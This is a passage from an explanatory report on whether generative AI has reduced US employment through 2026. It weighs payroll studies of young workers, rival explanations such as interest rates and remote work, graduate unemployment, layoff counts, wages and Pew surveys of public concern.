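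The better estimate depends on why jobs for graduates weakened. Employers may have cut back because AI can now do what college teaches. If so, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. Or graduates who spent part of their studies at home during the pandemic may have learned less, and then the control correctly removes a decline that AI didn't cause. The data can hardly separate the two explanations, because almost all graduate occupations are exposed to AI. In the least exposed fifth, no occupation has more than 35% graduates.

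Education cannot fully explain the gap between exposed and less exposed young workers, because the gap is also clear in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees. In occupations where more than 70% have degrees, employment fell at all levels of exposure, and exposure made much less difference.

Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations had also changed unusually before ChatGPT. Between 2018–19 and the middle of 2020, it rose by about 13 points in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed, because office staff could work from home. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain, and the two groups were roughly back where they had started by November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The decline then continued for about another 17 points, which is a fair reason to doubt that all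 of it was a return to normal after the pandemic. But the continued decline doesn't show that AI became the cause in November 2022.

The third weakness is that the gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, a national survey by the US Census Bureau. The survey covers workers at all kinds of employer, but its latest usable data are from 2024. The table shows young workers' employment growth from 2022 to 2024 in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus their growth in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points. A negative number means that employment grew less or fell further in the most exposed fifth.

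| Sector | ADP | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 | −1.9 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Goods-producing industries | −3.7 | +5.7 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 |

The national difference of 1.9 points is well within the margin of error. The ADP data and the national survey differ most for schools, hospitals and government, and give very similar results for professional, information and financial firms, where the gap is large. Those firms employ 34% of the young workers in the ADP sample but only about 22% of those in the national one, so ADP figures will overstate the problem nationally. Part of the discrepancy may come from a recent change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Without the weights,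 the national difference grows to about 4 points, which is less than a third of ADP's.

The ADP sample also leaves out new firms, because it includes only those present throughout the study period. Young people who would once have joined a large company may now work for start-ups missing from the data. Including firms that entered or left ADP's records gives similar results, but ADP has few very small clients.

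In a summary of the latest revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the economists describe their findings as patterns rather than estimates of AI's effect, and say that no single study is definitive.

### The dispute over interest rates and remote work

In *Looking for the Ladder* (January 2026), Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet argue instead that young workers were suffering from the sharpest rise in US interest rates for four decades, which began in March 2022.

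Their best argument is that much of the decline came too early for AI to be a likely cause. In the 238 million American job advertisements they examined, vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Among the young software engineers and customer service workers whom the Stanford study used as examples, nearly half of the decline had happened by June 2023. For ChatGPT to have caused this, employers would have had to decide that a new and error-prone chatbot could replace junior staff, and reorganise around it, in about six months. OpenAI did not launch a version of ChatGPT for large companies until August 2023, and at the end of that year fewer than 10% of large businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the following six months.

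Iscenko and Curto Millet also explain how a general hiring freeze can look like discrimination against the young. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and nobody is hired or dismissed for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 loses a quarter of its members, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. An older group stays the same size because as many people age into it as age out.

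This explains why young workers would fall behind older ones, but the 19% compares young workers in exposed occupations with other young workers. Ageing can produce that gap only if hiring slowed more in exposed occupations than elsewhere. Iscenko and Curto Millet say it did, because of interest rates. They consider information, finance and professional services especially sensitive to borrowing costs, and these industries employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth.

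The Stanford economists replied in February 2026, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They used estimates by Gregor Zens and two colleagues of how strongly interest rates affect each occupation, and found that the occupations most exposed to AI were on average less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet had cited the same research to argue the opposite. In the August 2026 revision, controlling for this sensitivity left the 18-point difference between the most and least exposed occupations almost unchanged.

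The reply is weaker than it sounds, because Zens and his colleagues estimated sensitivity from interest-rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected goods-producing industries. The 2022 rise may have hit software firms harder than those estimates suggest. Better evidence against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept widening until at least June 2026, even though rates had stopped rising and later fell. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that the pattern was "not going away," whatever its cause.

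When the Stanford economists control for shocks to each firm, the decline in employment for young workers in exposed occupations becomes statistically significant only in 2024. They now attribute at least part of the earlier decline to causes other than AI. So interest rates may explain much of the initial decline, while AI may play a larger part in why it continued.

The concession also affects whether worry came before the job losses. If AI began to measurably reduce young people's jobs in 2024, the jump in Americans' concern between December 2022 and August 2023 came first. The raw figures show the decline starting in late 2022, a few months before the jump, but AI is least likely to be responsible for that early part. By contrast, when worry about jobs rose between 2025 and 2026, young workers in exposed occupations had already been falling behind for at least a year, whatever the cause.

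Remote work is the other main explanation. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT and that remote work seemed a likelier cause than AI. Beginners learn a lot from sitting near colleagues, so an employer whose staff work from home may prefer people who already know the job. OPB also reports a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis, which found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment.

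AI and remote work are difficult to separate as explanations because most jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online professional profiles, found that the link between AI exposure and hiring weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same test on ADP's records, the link with AI grew stronger and the link with remote work mostly disappeared. They attribute the different results to the data. They also found slower growth for exposed young workers in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, and remote work is a poor explanation for that.

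### Unemployment among recent graduates in summer 2026

If employers were hiring fewer young office workers, graduate unemployment should have risen. In early 2026 Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, said he was worried that the year's graduates could face the highest graduate unemployment rate in years, even without a recession.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) tested that worry with the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They looked at people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying, and focused on June, July and August. Unemployment in this group is nearly 2 percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, because a new class has just started looking for work. Comparing summer with spring would therefore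 suggest a worsening job market in any year.

According to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026), 7.3% of recent college graduates were unemployed in summer 2026, compared with 7.8% in summer 2024 and 6.3% in summer 2022. The class of 2026 therefore faced lower unemployment than the class of 2024, but higher unemployment than the class of 2022, which entered an unusually strong labour market.

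The official unemployment rate counts only people who have recently looked for work, so it leaves out those who have given up. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* warns that this makes it a poor guide to how young graduates are doing. To address this, Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who said they wanted a job but were not searching, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". Including them raised the rate by nearly 2 percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no statistically significant increase in summer 2026.

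They also used difference-in-differences to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with people of the same age without degrees. Unemployment among recent graduates had not risen significantly relative to either group. Across occupations, they found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was linked to how easily people could do the work remotely, which fits Deming's explanation better than the Stanford one.

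Other researchers are also cautious about blaming AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* found that unemployment had risen over three years among young people both with and without degrees. It argues that AI is unlikely to be the main cause, because the work done by those without degrees is less exposed to AI. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since graduates who fail to find office jobs may take shop and restaurant jobs that people without degrees would have had. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says AI's effects so far are more nuanced than talk of an "AI jobs apocalypse" suggests, but that AI may be part of the reason young workers are struggling.

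### How both results can be true

The ADP study counts jobs in particular occupations, while Fairlie and Wu count people without work. A young woman who wanted to be a junior analyst but became a hotel manager is in neither count.

An invented group of 1,000 graduates shows how far this can go. Suppose that 6.3% of them were unemployed in 2022, as Fairlie and Wu found, and that a little over half of the rest worked in exposed occupations. Then let employment change by the percentages in the Stanford study:

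| | 2022 | Change | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In exposed jobs | 500 | −11% | 445 |
| In less exposed jobs | 437 | +10% | 481 |
| Unemployed | 63 | | 74 |

Unemployment rises from 6.3% to 7.4%, almost exactly what Fairlie and Wu measured. The match is partly luck, because the split between the two kinds of job is invented, and unemployment would have risen further with more graduates in exposed jobs. But the calculation shows that a 19% gap in one set of figures can amount to about one extra unemployed person per hundred in the other.

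Recent graduates are a small part of the Current Population Survey, so their unemployment rate varies by chance, and a finding of "no significant increase" does not rule out a rise of one percentage point. Fairlie and Wu also left out anyone still enrolled, so their method would miss graduates who stayed at university because they could not find work. It would also miss those who accepted jobs that did not need a degree. The findings are harder to reconcile with claims of large job losses. If AI had eliminated a big share of entry-level work by the summer of 2026 without creating other openings, unemployment among new graduates should have been far higher than in 2024, but it was lower.

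### Employers that adopted AI, and evidence from Denmark and Germany

Exposure scores cannot show which employers use AI. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger therefore compared American firms that had adopted generative AI with those that had not. They used online résumés and job advertisements covering about 285,000 firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations, as 10,599 firms (3.7%) had.

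From early 2023, junior employment at firms that advertised for AI specialists (the "adopters") fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept growing. As in the ADP records, the relative decline came from slower hiring rather than more departures. This supports the Stanford finding with different data and a different comparison. But firms that recruit AI specialists are unusual, and many may have been reorganising for other reasons. Firms whose staff use ChatGPT every day also count as non-adopters if they never advertised for a specialist. And as in the Stanford study, the decline began soon enough after ChatGPT appeared to raise doubts that AI caused it.

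In late 2023 and 2024, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 Danish workplaces for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then used difference-in-differences to compare workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not. Chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 1%.

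People who already have jobs are the least likely to suffer from a hiring freeze, so their pay is weak evidence about beginners. However, Humlum and Vestergaard also found, as Iscenko and Curto Millet report, that workplaces that adopted AI created and eliminated jobs at the same rate as others. Denmark had a similar decline in early-career employment, but the comparison between workplaces indicated that AI was not the cause. This seriously challenges the American studies, because the Danish data on who was using AI were much better.

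The Danish evidence doesn't settle whether AI has reduced jobs for young workers in the United States, where employers can change their workforces more freely. The Danish surveys also ended in 2024, about when the Stanford estimate with firm controls first became statistically significant. Comparing AI adopters with other employers can also miss an effect on both groups. For example, a company without AI might stop hiring juniors because it expects to buy AI tools soon.

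In 2026 the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, introduced an early indicator of AI's effects on the German labour market. *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) reports that employment of people starting their careers was falling in highly exposed occupations, while total employment remained stable. The institute's president, Clemens Fuest, saw no sign of broad job losses but said that people starting out were "the first to feel the change". The American pattern has therefore appeared in a second large economy, but in both countries the fall could have causes other than AI. German employers had earlier responded to industrial robots mainly by hiring fewer young people.

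## Total employment, pay and layoffs attributed to AI

The slowdown in hiring young people for jobs exposed to AI has had little visible effect on overall American employment. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, slightly lower than when Amodei warned in May 2025 that it could reach 10–20%. But total employment was barely growing, and by the autumn some analysts were finding links between AI and unemployment in particular industries.

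### Unemployment and payrolls in November 2026

US payrolls fell by 6,000 jobs in November, but the unemployment rate also fell, from 4.1% to 4.0%. Analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000 jobs (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

The job count and the unemployment rate come from separate surveys. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) takes the job count from the payroll records of about 119,000 businesses and public agencies, and the unemployment rate from interviews with people in about 60,000 households. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which is everyone either working or unemployed. Only people who have recently looked for work count as unemployed, so someone who gives up looking drops out of both numbers, and the rate falls even though nobody has found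 a job.

In October, 7.068 million people were unemployed in a labour force of 170.683 million. The labour force then shrank by about 178,000. Suppose that all of those people had been unemployed and stopped looking:

October: 7.068 / 170.683 = 4.14%

November: (7.068 − 0.178) / (170.683 − 0.178) = 4.04%

After rounding, that accounts for the whole fall from 4.1% to 4.0%. In reality, some of the people who left the labour force had probably retired from jobs, while some unemployed people found work. The household survey is also too small to measure such changes precisely. The Bureau considers a monthly change in total employment statistically significant only if it is at least about 650,000.

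Rainey reports that the labour force shrank by 1 million over the year. When fewer people want work, an economy needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady, as follows from the automation commission's 1966 arithmetic. Low unemployment in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of strong demand for workers than it would be if the labour force were growing.

The loss of 6,000 jobs is just as uncertain, because a monthly change in payrolls has to be about 122,000 jobs to be statistically significant. Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026) quotes the Bureau's own description, "essentially unchanged", which is fairer than most headlines. The Bureau also lowered its estimates of job gains in September and October, previously 60,000 and 165,000, by a combined 78,000. With those revisions, employers added about 141,000 jobs over the three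 months to November, or 47,000 a month. The average over the year before October was 48,000, so job growth had been slow all year and did not suddenly stop in November.

AI does not obviously explain the weak month. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transport and warehousing 13,000 and government 12,000, and AI can do little of the work in a hotel or restaurant. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggests that high interest rates and inflation were making employers cautious. Professional and business services, which include many office jobs exposed to AI, added 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026. AI is a more plausible cause of the loss of about 33,000 jobs from August to October in the information industry, which includes publishing and software.

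### Few layoffs and little hiring

Official figures also show the "low-hire, low-fire" pattern that the Stanford economists found in payroll records. In September employers laid off 1.6 million people, or 1% of those on their payrolls, and hired 5.4 million, or 3.4%. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that new claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week over the four weeks to early November, the lowest since records began.

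Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that both rates were the same in October. The share of workers who quit fell slightly to 2.1%. People tend to quit less when they doubt they can find a better job, so workers whose jobs are quite safe can still feel stuck.

Job openings, by contrast, rose by 214,000 in October. They rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, but fell overall in the rest of the economy. If AI were steadily replacing office staff, openings would be least likely to grow in these two industries. One month of data is weak evidence, and employers can advertise posts without filling them, but a separate series is consistent with the rise. In September, advertisements on the job site Indeed were not lower than a year earlier, for the first time in almost four years (Berger, 2026, *High Frequency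 Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*).

### Yale's comparison with computers and the internet

Total employment can stay level while people move out of the occupations that AI affects. Researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab, a policy research centre, therefore looked at the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each occupation. One of the researchers explains in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if generative AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk.

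The researchers measured the change with a dissimilarity index. For each occupation, take the difference between its share of workers now and at the start, ignore whether it is a rise or a fall, add up the differences and halve the total:

index = ½ × sum of |share now − share at the start|

Suppose an economy has only three occupations. Clerks fall from 30% of workers to 25%, nurses rise from 30% to 33%, and builders rise from 40% to 42%. The index is ½ × (5 + 3 + 2) = 5 points, so 5% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. Halving the sum avoids counting each mover twice, once in the occupation that shrank and once in the one that grew.

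Some change in the mix of occupations is normal, so the researchers compared the period after ChatGPT's release with the years when computers and the internet spread through workplaces. The mix changed by about 7 points between 1996 and 2002, according to a summary by the marketing company Stan Ventures. In the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release, it changed at a similar pace, about 1 point ahead of the internet period. The researchers concluded in October 2025 that the labour market had been broadly stable.

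A year later, their analysis of October 14, 2026 still showed no connection between their measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, as EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports. Changes in the mix of occupations were not clearly linked to AI's arrival either.

This is good evidence against very large displacement, but a smaller amount would barely change the index. About 163.6 million Americans were in work in October 2026. Most people would consider a million displaced workers a serious problem, but if AI had pushed that many into different occupations, the index would have risen by at most 0.6 points (1/163.6). That would be hard to distinguish from the several points of change that happen anyway.

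The index also does not account for age. If a company with 20 young programmers and 80 older ones replaces ten of the young ones with experienced recruits, programmers remain the same share of its staff and the index stays at zero. Yale's results are therefore compatible with the Stanford study of young workers, which also found that employment in exposed occupations as a whole had grown.

### Signs of an effect in autumn 2026

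In the autumn of 2026, analyses by the Financial Times and by Goldman Sachs linked exposure to AI with unemployment beyond technology jobs. Goldman had said in August that the effects were limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. By late October its analysts thought the effects had spread to finance, telecommunications and administrative services, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026).

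Goldman's economists compare industries by how many businesses in each use AI. In October they found a statistically significant link between AI use and higher unemployment in service industries, but the link with slower job growth was not statistically significant, the Chinese financial journalist 赵 reports in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！*. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that by December, higher AI use outside manufacturing went with both higher unemployment and weaker job growth, and that Goldman called the relationship statistically significant. The losses were concentrated in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs.

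The pattern has explanations other than AI. More than 60% of computing and publishing businesses use AI, compared with a quarter of all US workplaces, but technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. They might have cut staff in 2026 even without AI. Industry comparisons also miss some of the people most likely to be affected, because statisticians assign unemployed people to the industry of their last job. This leaves out people who have never had a job, including some graduates. There were 778,000 of these new entrants among the unemployed in October.

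As of June, Goldman's economists thought that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. Over a year that would be 132,000 jobs, or 0.08% of everyone in work. An effect that small would not show up in the national totals or in Yale's index, so Goldman's estimate for these industries and Yale's finding for the whole country could both be right.

AI also creates jobs. Goldman estimates that construction work connected with data centres has grown by 319,000 jobs more than the normal trend in construction since 2022. That is more than the 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Lichtenberg points out that one figure can't simply be subtracted from the other, because the layoffs leave out posts that companies never filled and the building jobs end when the building is finished. The new jobs also often go to different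 people. A graphic designer who loses her job in Chicago, for example, is unlikely to become an electrician in Louisiana.

### Pay

AI could make workers worse off even if they keep their jobs. If software can do the hardest part of a task, more people may be able to do the rest, and employers may be able to pay them less. Research on existing employees has found little sign of this so far. The Danish study found no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded in 2025 that American employers had adjusted mainly by changing how many people they employed, not what they paid.

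New graduates seem to have done worse. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, examines graduates by how exposed their college subjects are to AI. Among the most exposed, initial earnings fell by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying industries, and the share in work fell by 5 percentage points.

Such moves can explain why graduates' earnings fell while the Stanford economists found no obvious link between exposure and starting salaries. If 80 of 100 graduates get technology jobs at $80,000 and the other 20 work elsewhere for $45,000, their average pay is $73,000. If only 60 of the next year's 100 graduates get technology jobs, the average falls to $66,000, almost 10% lower. Economists who look only at salaries within each job would find no change, because both jobs still pay the same.

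The full 13% cannot confidently be attributed to AI. Technology companies cut hiring sharply after the pandemic, which would have lowered earnings for students who had prepared for those jobs even without AI. The figure also covers only initial earnings. Some graduates may catch up later, as people who start work in a bad year often do to some extent.

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, Edlich and Slok (2026) used difference-in-differences to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. Highly exposed occupations were those that scored at least 0.5 on Anthropic's index of how people use Claude. The study found a 6.7% decline in inflation-adjusted wage growth in these occupations after 2023, and no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok concluded that companies were benefiting from AI by holding down wages instead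 of cutting staff.

Edlich and Slok's "6.7% decline in wage growth" seems to mean that pay is about 6.7% lower than it would have been without AI. They estimate that 5.8 million workers are losing a total of $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each, which would be 6.7% of a salary of about $72,000. The phrase could also describe a much smaller change, such as wage growth of 2.8% a year instead of 3%, but that would not fit their estimate of the losses.

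The breakdown by group gives reason for caution. The estimated decline was 24.3% among service workers and 10.7% among the lowest-paid quarter, but the highest earners showed no significant effect. AI may have weakened the bargaining position of people with few other options. But wage growth in low-paid work was also unusually fast during the labour shortages of 2021 and 2022, and then slowed. If it slowed more in the exposed low-paid occupations than in the others, the method would attribute the difference to AI. Apollo also has a financial interest in how people see AI and the economy. That doesn't invalidate the result, but it would be more convincing if independent researchers found it with different data.

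National wage figures can't show whether AI has lowered pay. Average hourly pay rose by 3% over the year to November while prices rose by about 3.7%, so an average hour's pay bought roughly 0.7% less. That loss affected people in every kind of job, and inflation is enough to explain much of it.

### How Challenger counts attributed layoffs

The best-known monthly count of layoffs that employers attribute to AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. The company adds up the job cuts that US-based employers announce each month and sorts them by the reason the employer gives, without checking whether AI now does the work.

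The count also records planned job cuts rather than actual departures. In November, for example, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. People whose jobs are included in a monthly total may therefore still be employed years later, or may retire before being laid off.

The totals in the table come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and the numbers blamed on AI are also Challenger's.

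| Period in 2026 | All announced cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | Share attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of the job cuts they announced in November, more than a quarter of the total. But Challenger's count misses most layoffs, such as those that happen when restaurants close, building projects end or small firms let someone go without telling the press. Employers lay off about 1.6 million people in a typical month. The November cuts attributed to AI equal about 1.3% of that number, and the year's average of about 12,900 a month equals 0.8%.

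Neither percentage measures the true share of layoffs caused by AI, because nobody records the reasons for the other 1.5 million or so. A small accountancy firm might replace an assistant with software without announcing it. Still, AI would have to cause about 450,000 layoffs a month to account for 28% of the total, which is hard to reconcile with the record-low benefit claims at the time.

Announced job cuts of all kinds were 41% lower in the first 11 months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, when they reached 1,170,821. This doesn't show that AI was causing fewer job losses, because more than half of the decline came from government. Government cuts fell by 92%, to 23,794, which implies a drop of well over 250,000 from the unusually high total in 2025. In technology, the industry with the most cuts, they rose by 16%, to 178,450.

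The fall in total announced cuts also raised AI's share. If employers had announced as many cuts in 2026 as in 2025 and blamed AI for the same 142,393, the share would have been 12% instead of 21%.

### Whether companies blame AI for other cuts

Critics suspect that companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Telling investors that AI has made the business more efficient sounds better than admitting to hiring too many people or losing customers. More than half of the information technology companies in the Russell 3000, an index of large and small American firms, mentioned AI and labour together when they discussed their third-quarter results with investors, but this does not show that any of them were being dishonest.

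The monthly figures partly support the critics. Layoffs attributed to AI fell 97% between May and October, from 38,579 to 1,265, then rose again in November, although AI's usefulness did not change in that way. The number of news reports about AI and job losses also fell after the spring, according to 赵, so companies may mention AI more when others are talking about it. But even if every employer told the truth, the count would be erratic and would rise and fall with news coverage, because one large company can announce thousands of cuts in a day and journalists report on such announcements.

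Wilkins offers a weaker argument. He doubts that AI is behind the layoffs because there is little evidence that it makes workplaces more productive, and he cites a report that people who use AI work 90 minutes longer a day than those who don't. But busy people may be more likely to use AI. Employers can also cut staff because of what they hope AI will do, before any gain in productivity.

Some companies cut jobs because of AI even though AI doesn't take over the work. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said in April that AI was replacing the money for jobs, whether or not it was replacing individual jobs. A company that dismisses 500 people to pay for computer chips can truthfully name AI as the reason, but AI hasn't displaced those workers, because no machine is doing their work.

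The count of layoffs attributed to AI can also be too low. Lichtenberg notes that it leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that managers never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. Since AI has affected young workers mainly through hiring, these uncounted losses could be the larger part of the harm. Employers may also prefer not to mention AI because about half of Americans are mainly concerned about it and customers might object.

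These errors do not cancel out neatly, because a false claim about AI adds to the count of layoffs attributed to it, while an unfilled post belongs in a different count. Goldman's estimate that AI was reducing employment by 11,000 jobs a month is close to Challenger's average of 12,900, but neither figure confirms the other. Goldman estimated how far employment had fallen below trend in some industries, which includes posts left empty, while Challenger added up announced job cuts.

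History suggests that layoffs are still worth watching. Goldman's economists studied 25 occupations that earlier technologies had hit hard, including photo processors, typists, telephone operators and bank tellers. Employment in them fell by an average of 25% in five years. The share of workers leaving or losing their jobs each year rose in 19 of the 25, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Hiring slowed in only 13, by an average of 0.7 points. If AI follows the same course, the present slowdown in hiring would be unusual, and larger losses would show up as more people leaving or losing their jobs. But Goldman chose these occupations because they had suffered, so they are weak evidence of how often a new technology does this much damage.

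### Executives' forecasts and what happened

Amodei's forecast has until May 2030 to come true, but a year and a half after he made it, unemployment had not risen. For the rate to reach even 10% by the deadline, about 10 million more Americans would have to become unemployed in the 42 months from November 2026, an average of roughly 240,000 a month. Richard Hanania, a political writer whom Lichtenberg quotes, thought people had to try very hard to see any progress towards that level.

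Altman has also said that he had expected more job displacement by now. The remark is useful because executives seldom publicly compare their expectations with what happened. It is weaker evidence about the future, since the head of an AI company has good reason to play down job losses when the public is worried about them. Fairlie and Wu found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, despite Larry Fink's concern about that year's graduates.

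Less dramatic forecasts have been more accurate. In October 2025 two Goldman economists expected "jobless growth", in which the economy expands while employment hardly rises, a fair description of the following year. Businesses took up AI faster than they had expected, but it caused fewer job losses than some executives had expected. The share of workplaces using AI reached 25.0% in the autumn of 2026, 2.3 percentage points more than firms had predicted six months earlier.

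One reason may be that AI can do a task without being able to replace the person who does it. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, estimated in November 2026 that about ten people with AI could handle much of the analysis done by the council, which had roughly 35 staff in his time. He was assessing AI's abilities rather than recommending cuts, and he thought meetings, testimony and persuading politicians were harder to automate. Another former council economist, Casey Mulligan, said AI tools he built in two federal offices had helped increase demand for economists.

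The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects checking and supervision to make up more of people's work as AI does more of the core tasks. Hanania adds that managers may keep staff they no longer need because they like having people to manage, want someone to share the blame or feel bad about firing them. His explanations are speculation, but they fit a year in which companies bought a lot of AI and laid off few people.

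Goldman's economists think the layoffs have only been delayed. The bank's Joseph Briggs argues that companies have historically saved such cuts for downturns (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerical work and machine operation, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. If that pattern holds, low layoffs in a growing economy are a poor guide to AI's eventual effect on jobs.

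The one in 11 comes from a simple calculation. In past data, each 1% rise in productivity due to technology led to job losses and departures of up to about 0.6% of workers. Goldman expects AI to raise productivity by 15% in the end:

15 × 0.6 = 9%

The calculation assumes that a gain of 15% has 15 times the effect of a gain of 1%, which nobody has been able to test. It also counts people who quickly find other work. The same research found that each 1% gain raised unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 points at its peak, and that the effect faded after about two years. If the 15% arrived evenly over ten years, unemployment would be roughly 1 point higher than otherwise at any one time. An economist can therefore expect AI to displace millions of people and still expect unemployment far below Amodei's 10–20%, unless the change comes much faster or a recession concentrates it in a year or two.

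## Who worries, who is affected and what the worry changes

Losing work to AI does not seem to be the main reason people worry about it. People past retirement age are at least as concerned as young people, and many more workers fear for their jobs than say they have lost one to AI. Young Americans have become much more concerned since 2024, which may be partly because employers have stopped hiring some of them for office jobs. The worry may already be steering students away from computer science, but there is less evidence that it affects household finances or votes.

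### Concern by age

In June 2026, 55% of adults under 30 told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI, the first time a majority of that age group had said so. McClain and Park give the figures by age, including the share who expect AI to lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years.

| Age | More concerned, 2021 | More concerned, 2024 | More concerned, 2026 | Fewer jobs, 2024 | Fewer jobs, 2026 |
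|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 39% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 47% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 56% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 59% | 59% | 58% | 63% |

Between 2024 and 2026, concern rose by 16 points among adults under 30 and by no more than 4 in any older group. The timing fits the evidence on hiring. When the Stanford economists controlled for shocks to each firm, they found that the decline in jobs for early-career workers in exposed occupations became statistically significant in 2024. The share of young adults expecting fewer jobs also rose, by 12 points. That rise is probably not chance, because even if Pew had interviewed only 160 people under 30 each time, giving a margin of error of 8 points, the margin on the change would be about 11 points.

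Yet too few young people can have lost work to explain the rise directly. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP payroll records fell by only about 2% in three and a half years, whatever the cause. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* reports that unemployment among graduates under 29 has been 3.7% since 2022, compared with 3.1% before the pandemic. Many young people must be reacting to a friend's experience, to what they have heard or to the prospect of looking for work themselves. Most also think AI will make creativity and human connection scarcer.

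The forecast also rose by 8 points among people aged 30 to 49, although employment of experienced workers in exposed occupations had grown. If forecasts simply followed harm, the forecast should have changed much less in this group than among younger people.

Most Americans aged 65 and over no longer work, so the 59% who are mainly concerned about AI can't be worried chiefly about losing their own jobs. They are also the age group least likely to expect fewer jobs. Some may be worried about their grandchildren's prospects, and others about fraud, privacy or fake videos. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern about AI fell by 9 percentage points in two years while the share expecting fewer jobs rose slightly, which also suggests that the two questions measure different things.

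Harm to young workers may therefore help explain why young adults' concern rose after 2024, but it can't explain why about half of every older age group was already concerned by then.

### Exposure, income and daily use

Occupation gives a more direct test than age. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, workers in the more exposed half of occupations put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 21% on average, compared with 16% in the less exposed half. The more exposed workers do worry more, but the five-point gap is small compared with the 16% chance that even less exposed workers expect.

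Worry also seems to depend on what people use AI for. Among workers who used it in their jobs, Hartley and colleagues compared those with above-median fear with those below the median. The more fearful were more likely to use AI for programming (17% compared with 13%) and for designing technology (19% compared with 13%), while the less fearful were more likely to use it for writing (49% compared with 34%). A manager who uses AI to tidy up emails may see it as a convenience, whereas a programmer who watches it write working code has seen it do the main part of her job. But people who use AI for technical work may also work in insecure occupations, in which case the tasks did not cause the fear.

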